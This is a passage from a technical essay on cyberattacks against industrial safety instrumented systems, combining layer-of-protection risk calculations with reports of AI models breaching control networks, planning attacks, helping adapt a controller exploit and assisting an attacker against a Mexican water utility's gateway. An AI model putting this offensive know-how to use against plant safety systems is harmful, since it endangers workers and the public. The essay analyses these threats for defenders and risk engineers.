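The attacker ends up with both systems by attacking each directly or by going through one to the other, so the probability of losing both is

b × s + b × (1 − s) × x + s × (1 − b) × y

Without a data link between the systems, x and y are zero and only b × s remains, which is the independent case.

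The next step is to put this into the LOPA. Let S mean that the SIS has failed and B that the BPCS has failed, in each case either physically or through an attack. The expected number of accidents a year is then

P(S and B) × (E + A) + P(S) × C

E is the yearly frequency of causes outside the control system, such as a valve left in the wrong position. A is the frequency of attacks, and C is the frequency of physical control failures. All three already include the reduction from the other protection layers. A cause outside the control system leads to an accident only if both the BPCS and the SIS fail. When the BPCS has failed physically, the SIS is the only one of the two left.

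The worked case is a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The process was simulated, but the control system was real, on a test bed at Qatar University. The tolerable frequency was 10⁻⁶ a year. The other layers were a dike around the tank, with a PFD of 0.01, and workers who could isolate the reactor by hand, with a PFD of 0.1. With these layers included, E was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, A was 10⁻⁵ and C was 10⁻⁴ a year.

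To estimate b, the researchers drew an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to a takeover. They gave each step a probability based on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws. This gave b = 0.033, and a similar tree gave y = 0.28. The values of s and x depend on the design of the SIS, so the researchers used the calculation to set requirements for them.

| Assumption about attacks on the SIS | Risk reduction factor the SIF needs |
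|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA, no attacks | 113 |
| Attacks on the BPCS, but a perfectly secure SIS | 117 |
| s = 0.003 and x = 0.0426 | 500 |
| s above 0.0067, or x above 0.13 | No value is high enough |

Both 113 and 500 are within SIL 2, so a company that specified only the SIL might not notice the difference. The last row matters more because it gives the limits above which attacks on the SIS alone use up the tolerable risk, and no amount of redundant hardware can compensate. An ordinary LOPA has no such limit, because a better SIF can always make up for a weaker layer elsewhere.

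Cyber LOPA therefore gives SIS designers three targets instead of one. For this reactor, they need a risk reduction factor of at least 500, a probability of direct takeover of at most 0.003, and a link that lets through no more than about one in 23 of the attackers who already control the BPCS. The targets affect each other. Tantawy and colleagues assume a first design with a factor of 600, a better-protected link (x = 0.03) and a slightly easier direct attack (s = 0.004). At those probabilities the SIS would need a factor of about 650, so the design falls short.

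The equation probably understates deliberate accidents, though. With the design targets above, P(S and B) is about 0.0028, so attacks as an initiating event contribute 0.0028 × 10⁻⁵, less than 3 percent of the total. Almost all the calculated risk comes from accidental demands, some of which occur while the SIS is compromised. The equation therefore mainly models an attacker who disables the SIS and waits for an accidental demand.

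The low share depends on whether the assumed 0.01 attacks a year are attempts or successful attacks, and the paper describes them as both. If they are attacks that have already taken over the BPCS, the SIS would fail in about 7 percent of them. The attacks would then cause 7 × 10⁻⁷ overflows a year, and the total would rise to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, well above the target. The calculation also keeps the full credit for the workers, even though the attacker may control the screens that would warn them.

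### The vessel under attack

A simpler version of the calculation is enough for the vessel. Suppose that attackers take over the BPCS with a probability of 0.01 a year, and that in 3 cases out of 10 they go on to disable the SIF. Both figures are illustrative. The attackers then raise the pressure, and the relief valve fails to open with its usual probability of 0.01. The expected frequency of ruptures caused by attacks is

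0.01 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This rate is about seven times the 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year from random failures and three times the tolerable rate. Without the relief valve, it would be 3 × 10⁻³ a year, or about one rupture every 330 years.

A more reliable SIF would hardly change the result. Extra transmitters and a second shutdown valve might cut the PFD tenfold, to 0.00044. Random failures would then cause only 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year, but attacks would still cause 3 × 10⁻⁵, because the attacker would disable the improved SIF just as they disabled the original.

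The company would do better to make the SIS harder to reach. Random failures use up part of the tolerable rate, leaving 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for attacks. Staying within that limit would require that no more than about 5 percent of the attackers who take over the BPCS also reach the SIF, instead of the assumed 30 percent.

The relief valve's PFD applies only to the overpressure that the designer sized the valve for, which usually results from one or two faults. An attacker who controls many valves at once may be able to produce a larger overpressure, so the company should also check the relief valve against combinations of upsets that would be too unlikely to consider if they could only happen by accident.

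### Did the concept fail, or the site?

Triton can be read as a failure of site practice, not of the concept of an independent SIS. The plant had left keys in the program position, misconfigured a firewall and treated alarms as routine. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, it had also connected the SIS to the operations network, against best practice. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* argues that simple procedures and change control, which typically cost very little, can prevent this kind of attack. Dragos says the SIS can be among the easiest parts of a plant to defend because it is simple and seldom changes. An unexpected connection to a safety controller therefore stands out more than one in an office network.

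I­t proves little that the plant shut down safely, because the shutdowns came from bugs in the malware.

Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion three days after the first public account of the malware. In Control Global's *Implications of the Triconex safety system hack* (2017), he argued that a plant that mixes control and safety has effectively lost safety. He wants the two systems to share no sensors, valves or operator screens, and points out that nuclear plants are forbidden to mix control and safety, while the standards for process plants still allow it. The FBI's warning that a similar attack could work on other makes of SIS supports his view. On the strictest version of this view, any programmable SIS on a network is a target, and a LOPA should not credit it as independent.

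Weiss's best example is a large power plant where a network action erased the logic in every processor of the control system. The plant avoided catastrophic damage because its safety systems were still hardwired and analogue. He does not name the plant or describe the event as an attack. The case shows that hardwired protection can survive the complete loss of a control system, but a separate programmable SIS might have survived it too.

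Giving programmable systems no credit at all would be too strict. If engineers left the SIF out of the vessel's LOPA, they would estimate 0.001 ruptures a year, which is far too pessimistic for plugged lines and stuck valves. The SIF should get its factor of 230 against those causes, however an engineer programs it, but very little credit against an attacker who has a route to its logic solver. A company can analyse attacks as a separate scenario with its own credits, instead of choosing one PFD for every cause.

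Whether good site practice is enough then depends on what protection remains if the SIS fails. On the vessel, practice has to bring the attacker's chance of getting from the BPCS to the SIF down from 30 percent to about 5 percent. Isolated networks, locked cabinets and keys in the run position could plausibly do that, though no proof test can confirm it. If the SIS were the last layer, with the same tolerable rate and the same 0.01 takeovers a year, the chance would have to be below one in 1,000. Claiming that figure would require great confidence in a plant's daily discipline, and Petro Rabigh left several keys in the wrong position despite having a sound architecture on paper. Weiss's conclusion is therefore the safer basis for design where the SIS is the last layer.

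### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

All of these calculations need attack probabilities, and many experts doubt that such numbers mean anything. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for opponents who gather information and compare their options before acting. Acting on an estimate can even make it wrong. If a company judges one route into the SIS unlikely and leaves it unguarded, an attacker who learns of this will choose that route. Brown and Cox conclude that such a judgment can be less accurate than a random guess.

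This dispute is old in terrorism research. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, report that a committee of the US National Research Council also considered it problematic to assign probabilities to opponents who adapt. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Ezell and his colleagues nevertheless defend conventional methods such as event trees.

The numbers in Cyber LOPA support the sceptics more than Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge. They consider the method's sensitivity acceptable when attack probabilities are small, because an error of 0.001 in s then changes the required risk reduction factor by only about 15 percent. But the effect is much larger at the design point they chose. If s were 0.004 instead of 0.003, the SIF would need a factor of about 1,400, which is SIL 3, instead of 500. At 0.005, no SIF could meet the target. Nobody can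 estimate the chance of a successful attack to within 0.001, so a company should not use the method to certify that a design meets its target.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the plant's owner doesn't know whether or when one will come, and a probability can express that uncertainty as a degree of belief. They admit that extrapolating from past cases is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government, which Triton appears to have been. But they think such models are mainly useful for comparing designs, because some comparisons hold over a wide range of inputs.

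The table below uses the vessel as an example, keeping the 30 percent chance of reaching the SIF and varying only the frequency of takeovers. All the inputs are again illustrative, and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁵.

| Takeovers of the BPCS per year | Ruptures per year with the relief valve | Ruptures per year without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
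| 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Without the relief valve, the vessel misses its target in every row. It would meet the target only if attackers took over the control system less than once in 30,000 years, an estimate nobody could defend. With the relief valve, the vessel meets its target only if takeovers happen less than about once in 540 years, which might be true of an obscure plant but not of a famous one.

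Leaving attacks out of the LOPA amounts to assuming that their probability is zero, which is harder to defend than any row of the table.

Brown and Cox's warning also applies to some protections more than others. An attacker who learns that a company relies on a firewall rule or on staff turning a key back can look for a day when someone forgets. A relief valve's spring can't be reprogrammed, even by an attacker who knows the company relies on it. A company can therefore ask what would prevent the accident if attackers already controlled both the BPCS and the SIS, without estimating how often attacks happen. For the vessel, a relief valve that works about 99 times in 100 would remain. For a furnace tube that overheats when its flow stops, there may be no remaining protection.

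## Has AI made an attack on safety controllers cheaper?

AI has made it cheaper to get into a plant's control network, and probably cheaper to work out how to cause damage from there. The main tests of 2026 do not show that it has made it cheaper to alter a safety controller unnoticed, which was the hardest part of the Triton attack and the part that failed.

The Triton attackers had to get into the control network, understand the process, and change the safety controllers while the plant kept running. AI can make any one of these steps easier without making the others easier.

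Most of the tests come from companies that sell security services. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested AI models as attackers and released one of its reports alongside the announcement of a product to counter such attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). Frenos sells simulated break-ins to industrial networks, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. Forescout and Dragos also sell protection for such networks. These companies choose which results to publish and benefit when customers are alarmed, though their results may well be right. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has no product to sell, and its results on network intrusion are broadly consistent with theirs.

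### Reaching the control network

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Booz Allen's October 2026 test of AI models on an isolated testbed in Virginia that stood in for a manufacturing plant. The testbed had hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, the software operators use to run a plant, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The testers told the models where the networks began and ended, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems.

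The models met all eight objectives. For the last, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. One model took just over 16 minutes to get through the perimeter, reach the control zone and start acting there. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers were in the office network for weeks or longer before they logged in to the engineering workstation.

The eight-out-of-eight result counts objectives, not attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate per run. The models also needed a person's approval before anything physical happened. They mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, so the test is better evidence of AI's speed than of its ability to defeat good security. Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route.

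An AI model found a gateway with open, already authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It also identified that it could send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. This matters for any SIS that shares a network with the control system. If a gateway like this can also write to the SIS, a separate logic solver adds much less protection than it appears to on the drawings.

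AISI has measured how far AI models get in two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network that takes 32 steps and one on an industrial control system that takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models, up to February 2026, completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven industrial steps on average and never more than three. A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

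AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports similar progress on shorter tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested were well ahead of that trend. A simulated network has no operators who might notice something odd, and a few steps on it may not resemble those at a real refinery, but it is hard to dispute that models are becoming more capable. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which covers ordinary computer networks, also found that a leading model could carry out a whole intrusion by itself.

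Attackers have begun to use these abilities. Dragos' *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an unknown attacker who broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, relying on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. One victim was the water utility in Monterrey. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude picked out the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway. Claude tried likely passwords, but the utility had chosen strong ones and the attempts failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

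The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that CISA has warned of attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet.

AI may save a single well-funded attacker only a modest amount, because breaking into the network was seldom the expensive part. *Launched* (2026), which presents Dragos's annual review, reports that 81 percent of the company's assessments found poor separation between office and industrial networks. In 73 percent of all the incidents Dragos has responded to, attackers had used stolen credentials for remote access. These figures come from Dragos's own customers, so they may not be typical. AI probably has a larger effect on how many attackers can get this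 far and how many plants each can try.

### Understanding the process

An attacker inside the control network still has to know what to do there. Help Net Security calls this knowledge the scarce ingredient in attacks on plants and supports the claim with two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder forced open valves in a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, the developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, wrote a working routine for spreading it on USB sticks but never finished the part that was supposed to change the process, and a coding mistake made the malware delete itself.

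*PLCBench* (August 2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real industrial controllers, starts from the same difficulty, that a valid command may not affect the plant. The command may be irrelevant to the process, the control program may soon overwrite it, or it may not last long enough to matter. On the pressurised vessel, for example, a command to open the control valve achieves little if the control loop closes it again within a second. Counting accepted commands would therefore overstate what an attacker can do.

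Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos gave 10 unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach set objectives. The October results cover nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
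| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models did not carry out any of these plans on a plant. They started with information that a real attacker would have to collect first, and Sabin does not explain how the researchers judged whether a plan had succeeded. But the researchers used a simple set-up, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

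The lower scores are less reassuring if an attacker can make several attempts. If a model produces a sound plan in 30 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one sound plan in five attempts is about 83 percent. The attacker would still have to recognise which plan was sound, and someone who doesn't understand the process may not be able to.

Help Net Security goes further and argues that Claude supplied the knowledge attackers usually lack in Monterrey, because it explained the gateway to an attacker who had not known it existed. This seems too strong. Recognising an industrial gateway in a list of devices is useful, but it takes much less knowledge than working out which valve positions will destroy a compressor. The Monterrey case is evidence that AI helps attackers find industrial targets, but not that it can tell them how to damage one.

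Still, AI might save a Triton-like team the most work here. Such a team has to read thousands of pages of drawings, trip settings and operating procedures, which language models can get through quickly. Attackers are already collecting this kind of material. According to the news aggregator daily.dev's summary of Dragos's annual report, Voltzite, a group linked to China, used engineering workstations at American energy companies to find out what would make a process shut down. A group that knows this can guess which protections it would have to defeat.

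Learned control could make attacks easier to prepare, because training a controller by reinforcement learning requires a simulator of the plant. An attacker who stole the simulator could test upsets without touching the real process. The risk is not new, since plants used simulators to train operators long before they had learned controllers, but more plants will now have good simulators. Companies should protect them as carefully as they protect the safety program.

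### Altering a safety controller unnoticed

None of the equipment that Pogorelec lists in the Booz Allen testbed is an SIS, though the list may be incomplete. The closest is a protective relay, which opens circuit breakers when it detects an electrical fault. A model found the relay's traffic on the network, classified the relay as safety-critical, and produced a plan to pose as a device that the relay was trying to contact. The plan might have let the model listen in and, under the right conditions, take control.

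This result is worrying because nobody had told the model that the relay existed or what it was for. But Pogorelec describes only a plan for a takeover. The model would also have needed to change how the relay behaved while the relay still appeared healthy, and keep it that way until a fault occurred. The Triton attackers failed at an equivalent step after months of preparation.

Forescout's experiment comes closer to the work that went into Triton. Jones (2026) reported it on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Forescout already had a program that exploited a known flaw in one model of industrial controller, and wanted to adapt it to a similar model. A researcher worked with Claude, which could study a copy of the firmware and test its attempts on a real controller.

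Claude repeatedly followed false leads. The researcher had to switch to a more capable version, point it to the relevant part of the firmware and help it interpret the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Claude then needed only 12 minutes to turn code that did nothing into two programs that sent messages from the controller. The researcher next asked for a more ambitious tool, one that would allow continuing remote control. One of Claude's attempts destroyed the device.

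The $535.74 excludes the researcher's time and the earlier sessions, so it understates the cost of the attack. Forescout accepts that, without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the program faster, for less money and without destroying the controller, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate any saving for this task. It does suggest that a saving is coming, because Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Models of that generation never got past the third step of AISI's industrial target, but Mythos Preview later completed the whole target.

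The experiment used an ordinary controller. A safety controller would be harder to attack, and a better AI model may not overcome the added difficulty. Claude learned by trial and error, and its attempts repeatedly crashed the controller. On a running SIS, a crash is likely to trip the plant, so an attacker who needs many attempts has to make them on another controller of the same model with the same firmware, and preferably with the same program and the same input and output cards. AI does not make that equipment cheaper or easier to buy, and a successful test on it does not guarantee that the code will work in the plant.

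Earlier Forescout research, done without AI, showed that attackers could override the safety system of a movable bridge. The attack took so much expertise that Forescout advised most organisations not to make defending against such attacks a high priority. It now thinks those organisations should reconsider. Forescout has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is reasonable for a plant whose SIS has no mechanical protection behind it, because a safety controller bought today may still be in service in 15 years.

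AI also makes it cheaper to wait for an engineer to turn a safety controller's key to the program position. Thomas points out that AI has no problem with patience and doesn't need sleep. A human team has to be paid while it waits, but an automated intruder costs very little to leave in place. The hours each key spends in the program position, and the alarms that report it, therefore matter more than they did in 2017.

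### Have attackers reached another SIS since 2017?

Attacks on industrial equipment have become more common. Since at least March 2026, a group that American agencies believe to be linked to Iran has connected to controllers in government facilities, water systems and energy companies, according to Help Net Security. The controllers were open to the internet, so the group could connect with the manufacturers' configuration software, without exploiting a flaw. It copied project files and changed the values on operators' screens. Pogorelec reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over about six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a gas turbine plant in Britain for four days. In Poland, attackers struck small power producers and damaged industrial devices as well as computers.

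These accounts describe ordinary controllers, valves and screens, and do not mention tampering with an SIS, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Fewer than half of Dragos's assessments found adequate monitoring of the industrial network, and 82 percent of organisations had no clear rule for when an odd event in the plant should lead to a cyber investigation. Petro Rabigh had no such rule in practice in June 2017, when its engineers treated the first trip as a mechanical problem. Another company could have made the same mistake since then without anyone knowing.

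### What the whole attack might cost

Nobody outside the group that built Triton knows how much work it took, but an invented example shows why it matters which part of the work AI speeds up. Suppose a team needs 5 person-months to reach the control network, 10 to understand the process, and 15 to develop and test code for the safety controllers. AI cuts the time to reach the network by 90 percent and the time to understand the process by half, but doesn't speed up the work on the code. For a second plant with the same controllers, the team already has most of the code and needs only 2 person-months to adapt it.

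| Person-months of work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 | 0.5 + 5 + 15 = 20.5 |
| Second plant with the same controllers | 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 | 0.5 + 5 + 2 = 7.5 |

The first attack becomes about a third cheaper and the second more than half cheaper, even though AI has contributed nothing to the controller code. In 2017 Dragos found it reassuring that each new target would need fresh work. That was justified then but is becoming less so, because much of the work is reading and understanding, the part AI is most likely to speed up.

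If AI makes the BPCS easier to take over, the SIS also has to meet a stricter requirement, even if the SIS is no easier to attack. In the earlier calculation for the vessel, which assumed one takeover of the BPCS every 100 years, the company could tolerate about 5 percent of takeovers reaching the SIF. If AI tripled the number of takeovers, the limit would fall to about 2 percent.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

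Defenders have access to the same models. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Department of Energy officials say that AI helps them find weaknesses in the electricity grid and trace how critical systems depend on one another. The department's cybersecurity office, CESER, has built Stormbreaker with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a testbed for evaluating language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial networks (CESER, 2026). Experts who spoke to Alspach for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) expect AI to help both attackers and defenders. None of this work is specifically about safety controllers.

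Manufacturers could use AI to search their own firmware for flaws before attackers do, but plants are slow to update an SIS because they have to review the change, test it and usually stop production. Years after Schneider fixed the flaw that Triton exploited, some plants were still running controllers that had it. An attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day, so if AI helps everyone find flaws faster, attackers will benefit first unless plants also update faster.

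Forescout recommends using AI to examine firmware and security notices, with human experts making any decision that affects safety. Claude destroyed one of Forescout's own controllers by writing to the wrong part of its memory while doing what the researcher had asked. A defender's agent could make the same mistake, so the rule should be stricter. Any AI that tests a safety controller should work on a spare one in a laboratory, with no connection to the controller protecting the plant.

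## Does heavier reliance on learned control weaken the barrier without an attack?

It can, even if nobody changes the safety program. The vessel's SIF protects less if it has to act more often, or if the learned controller and the trip rely on the same wrong reading. An AI tool may also introduce a mistake into the SIF's specification, and operators may lose the skill to stop an upset before it reaches the trip point. However, a good learned controller can make a plant safer.

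### More demands on the same SIF

The vessel's LOPA multiplies 0.1 demands a year by a PFD of 0.0044, a calculation that is accurate only while demands are rare. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) puts the usual rate between one demand in 10 years and one in 10,000 years, so the vessel is already at the top of that range. A learned controller could raise the rate further by running the process closer to its limits, or by failing where an ordinary control loop would have worked.

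A formula that holds for any demand rate needs three quantities: the rate λ at which the SIF develops dangerous hidden failures, the interval T between tests, and the average number D of demands per year, which arrive at random. Technicians discover a hidden failure either at the next test or when the SIF does not act on the next demand, and they repair it at once.

If the SIF fails at a time s after a test, T − s remains until the next one. The probability that at least one demand arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−D(T−s)). Because λT is small, the failure is about equally likely at any moment between tests, so the average probability is

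(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [1 − e^(−D(T−s))] ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)

Multiplying by the failure rate gives the SIF's hazard rate, the number of times a year that a demand finds it newly failed:

λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

When DT is small, the bracket is close to DT/2, and the formula becomes the demand rate times the PFD, as in the LOPA. When DT is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the hazard rate approaches λ, because after almost every failure a demand occurs before the next test.

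The vessel's λ is 0.00876 a year and T is one year. The relief valve still stops 99 in 100 of the upsets that the SIF misses.

| Demands per year | Hazard rate of the SIF, per year | Ruptures per year | Ruptures per year by simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00042 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.0032 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.0079 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only the first row meets the target of 10⁻⁵. The vessel can tolerate about one demand every four years.

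The formula agrees well with a simulation that also allowed for repair time, reported in Tveit's *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (2015). For DT of 0.1, 1 and 10, the simulated hazard rate was 4.7, 35.6 and 89.0 percent of the failure rate, while the formula gives 4.8, 36.8 and 90.0 percent.

The third column of the table assumes that somebody notices when the SIF does not act. If the relief valve opens and the pressure falls, but nobody investigates why the shutdown valve stayed open, the SIF remains broken until the yearly test. Until then, the relief valve is the only protection against further demands, and the rupture rate is the one in the last column. At ten demands a year, investigating each one lowers the rupture rate by more than a factor of five.

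A redundant SIF makes this harder, because one working channel can hide the other's failure. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a two-channel system and found that frequent demands can act as extra tests, but only if staff record each demand and check the individual components afterwards. They also found that when demands are neither rare nor frequent, the standard formula for frequent demands can overstate the system's safety. For a single channel, both standard formulas are conservative, according to slides by Lundteigen (2024). A company that duplicates parts of a SIF to cope with a busier process should therefore simulate the SIF.

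### A steadier controller can lower the demand rate or raise it

A learned controller that holds the pressure more steadily than its predecessor should trigger the safety instrumented function less often, but whether it does depends on how the company uses the improvement.

In a hypothetical case, the vessel's pressure normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 bar, and the setpoint is 10 bar below the trip point, a margin of five standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, the pressure reaches the trip point at a rate proportional to e^(−m²/2), where m is the margin in standard deviations. A learned controller then reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 bar.

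If the company leaves the setpoint alone, m rises to 6.7 and pressure swings reach the trip point over 10,000 times less often. If it raises the setpoint by 3 bar to get more out of the plant, m falls to 4.7 and the swings reach the trip point about five times as often as before. In both cases, operators would see a steadier pressure on their screens.

Real pressures don't follow a bell curve far from the average, and most demands on the safety system come from faults such as plugged lines. A learned controller may handle these faults better or worse than the old one did, so the demand rate has to be measured. The published accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili report energy savings but no trip counts.

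Measuring the demand rate on one vessel takes a long time. If the true rate were one demand every four years, the most the vessel can tolerate, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in the first four years. It would take about 12 years without a demand to be 95 percent confident that the rate was lower.

A plant can detect an increase in demands sooner by also counting near misses, such as each time the pressure gets more than halfway from the setpoint to the trip point. It can also add up the demands on all its SIFs. Fifty functions with 0.1 demands a year each would produce about five a year, so a doubling should show up within two or three years. If the count exceeds what the LOPA assumed, the company can move the setpoints back or return to conventional control while it improves the SIF.

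### One wrong reading for the model and the trip

Separate transmitters can still share an error. A vessel might have a trip point of 100 bar and a shutdown valve that takes 5 seconds to close. If the pressure climbs 2 bar a second in the worst upset, it peaks at 110 bar, just below the 112 bar at which the relief valve opens.

A technician now calibrates the control and safety transmitters against the same faulty gauge, so both read 8 bar low. The SIF therefore trips at a real pressure of 108 bar, the peak rises to 118 bar, and the relief valve has to act every time. Neither system can detect the error, and the two transmitters' readings match.

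Pressure readings could be 8 bar too low under any controller, but a learned one may have used up the margin that used to absorb such errors. With a setpoint of 80 bar, the real pressure would be 88 bar. If the learned controller holds the reading at 94 bar because the plant runs best there, the real pressure is 102 bar, so the plant is above its intended trip point during normal operation.

A learned controller may also make instrument faults harder to spot. When the line to a pressure transmitter plugs, an experienced operator may notice that the control valve is unusually far open for the pressure on the screen. A controller that adjusts several valves at once can spread the correction among them, so no single valve looks abnormal.

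A learned detector could catch an error shared by two pressure transmitters, which comparing them would miss. In a vessel of boiling liquid, for example, pressure and temperature rise together, so a model that reads both could detect when the pressure reading doesn't match the temperature. This works only if the error began after the training data was collected. Otherwise the model will have learned to treat the faulty readings as normal.

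Some trips also depend on information from the BPCS. For example, a SIF may have a higher trip point during start-up, and the SIS may get the plant's current mode from the BPCS. If a learned controller reports "start-up" by mistake during normal running, it upsets the process and loosens the trip at the same time. The SIS can avoid this by determining the mode from its own sensors or from a key switch.

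Shared errors matter more as demands increase. At 0.1 demands a year, the vessel met its target as long as no more than about 0.6 percent of control failures also disabled the SIF. At 0.2 a year, that limit falls to about 0.06 percent, because random failures use up most of the tolerable rate. A company could double the demand rate, find in its LOPA that the vessel still just meets the target, and not realise that it had lost nearly all its allowance for shared errors.

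### Language models in hazard studies

A SIF exists because someone identified and recorded a hazard. Companies often do this in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen with more pressure, less flow, reversed flow and so on. If the team overlooks a scenario, the plant may get no SIF for it. Later tests won't reveal the gap, because they compare the SIS with its specification.

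Language models can now produce worksheets for a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same drawing and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, which generally receive much less credit in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) than a safety instrumented function (SIF) does.

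The models in that test, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In the more recent *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents worked on the design of an ammonia plant. They produced a HAZOP with 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions, and rated 59 of 104 risks as high or very high. They also calculated the required capacity of five relief valves, but did not size the valves' openings or the flare pipework. They listed eight further cases for which the drawings showed no relief device. All the agents' entries are marked as proposals, and no HAZOP team or relief engineer had reviewed them. The list of missing devices is useful, but without a review nobody knows how many scenarios the agents missed.

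Reviewing a HAZOP worksheet takes much longer than generating one with a language model. A workflow in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) fills about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, a team would need ten hours to check them. Liang and Sin relied on expert judgment to assess the results because they had few industrial studies for comparison. They present the output as a first draft for engineers, but a tired team may start approving rows that look professional without checking them properly.

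Models are also weak at deciding how reliable each SIF must be, at least judging by the car industry, which has its own version of safety integrity levels. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 industrial hazard cases. The models often described hazards plausibly, but the best score for assigning the level was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. They frequently misjudged whether a driver could still control the car. The equivalent question in a plant is whether an operator could still prevent the accident, and a model that was too optimistic about this would assign the SIF too low a SIL.

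Language models do better when their task is more constrained. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a structured database of the equipment, faults and protective actions in a small mixing and bottling plant. A conventional query extracted 15 rows of cause and effect, and a language model only rewrote them as explanations and formal rules. Its output contained no invented equipment, and automated checks found no conflicting rules. This use is promising, but the database covered only eight faults, and the method cannot find faults missing from the database.

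A sensible rule for hazard studies is that a model may add scenarios to the team's list but not remove any. The team should finish its own list before consulting the model, so that the model's answers don't narrow the team's thinking.

### Language models writing the safety program

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models program ordinary industrial controllers by running their programs against simulated machines that move parts and hand them over. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of easy cases and 25 percent of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In the hard cases, its programs broke a safety rule 65 percent of the time when controlling motion and 32 percent of the time when handling materials.

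Each model made three separate attempts at every task, without tools, feedback from the simulator or a chance to revise, so a newer model working as an agent would probably do much better. However, adding automated checks didn't consistently help GPT-5.5. One reason is that a model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. In one case, an AI workflow wrote a program and the properties to check it against. Both required the receiving device to confirm that it had the part before the first device let go, but the receiver could confirm only afterwards. The program passed its check but could not finish the job.

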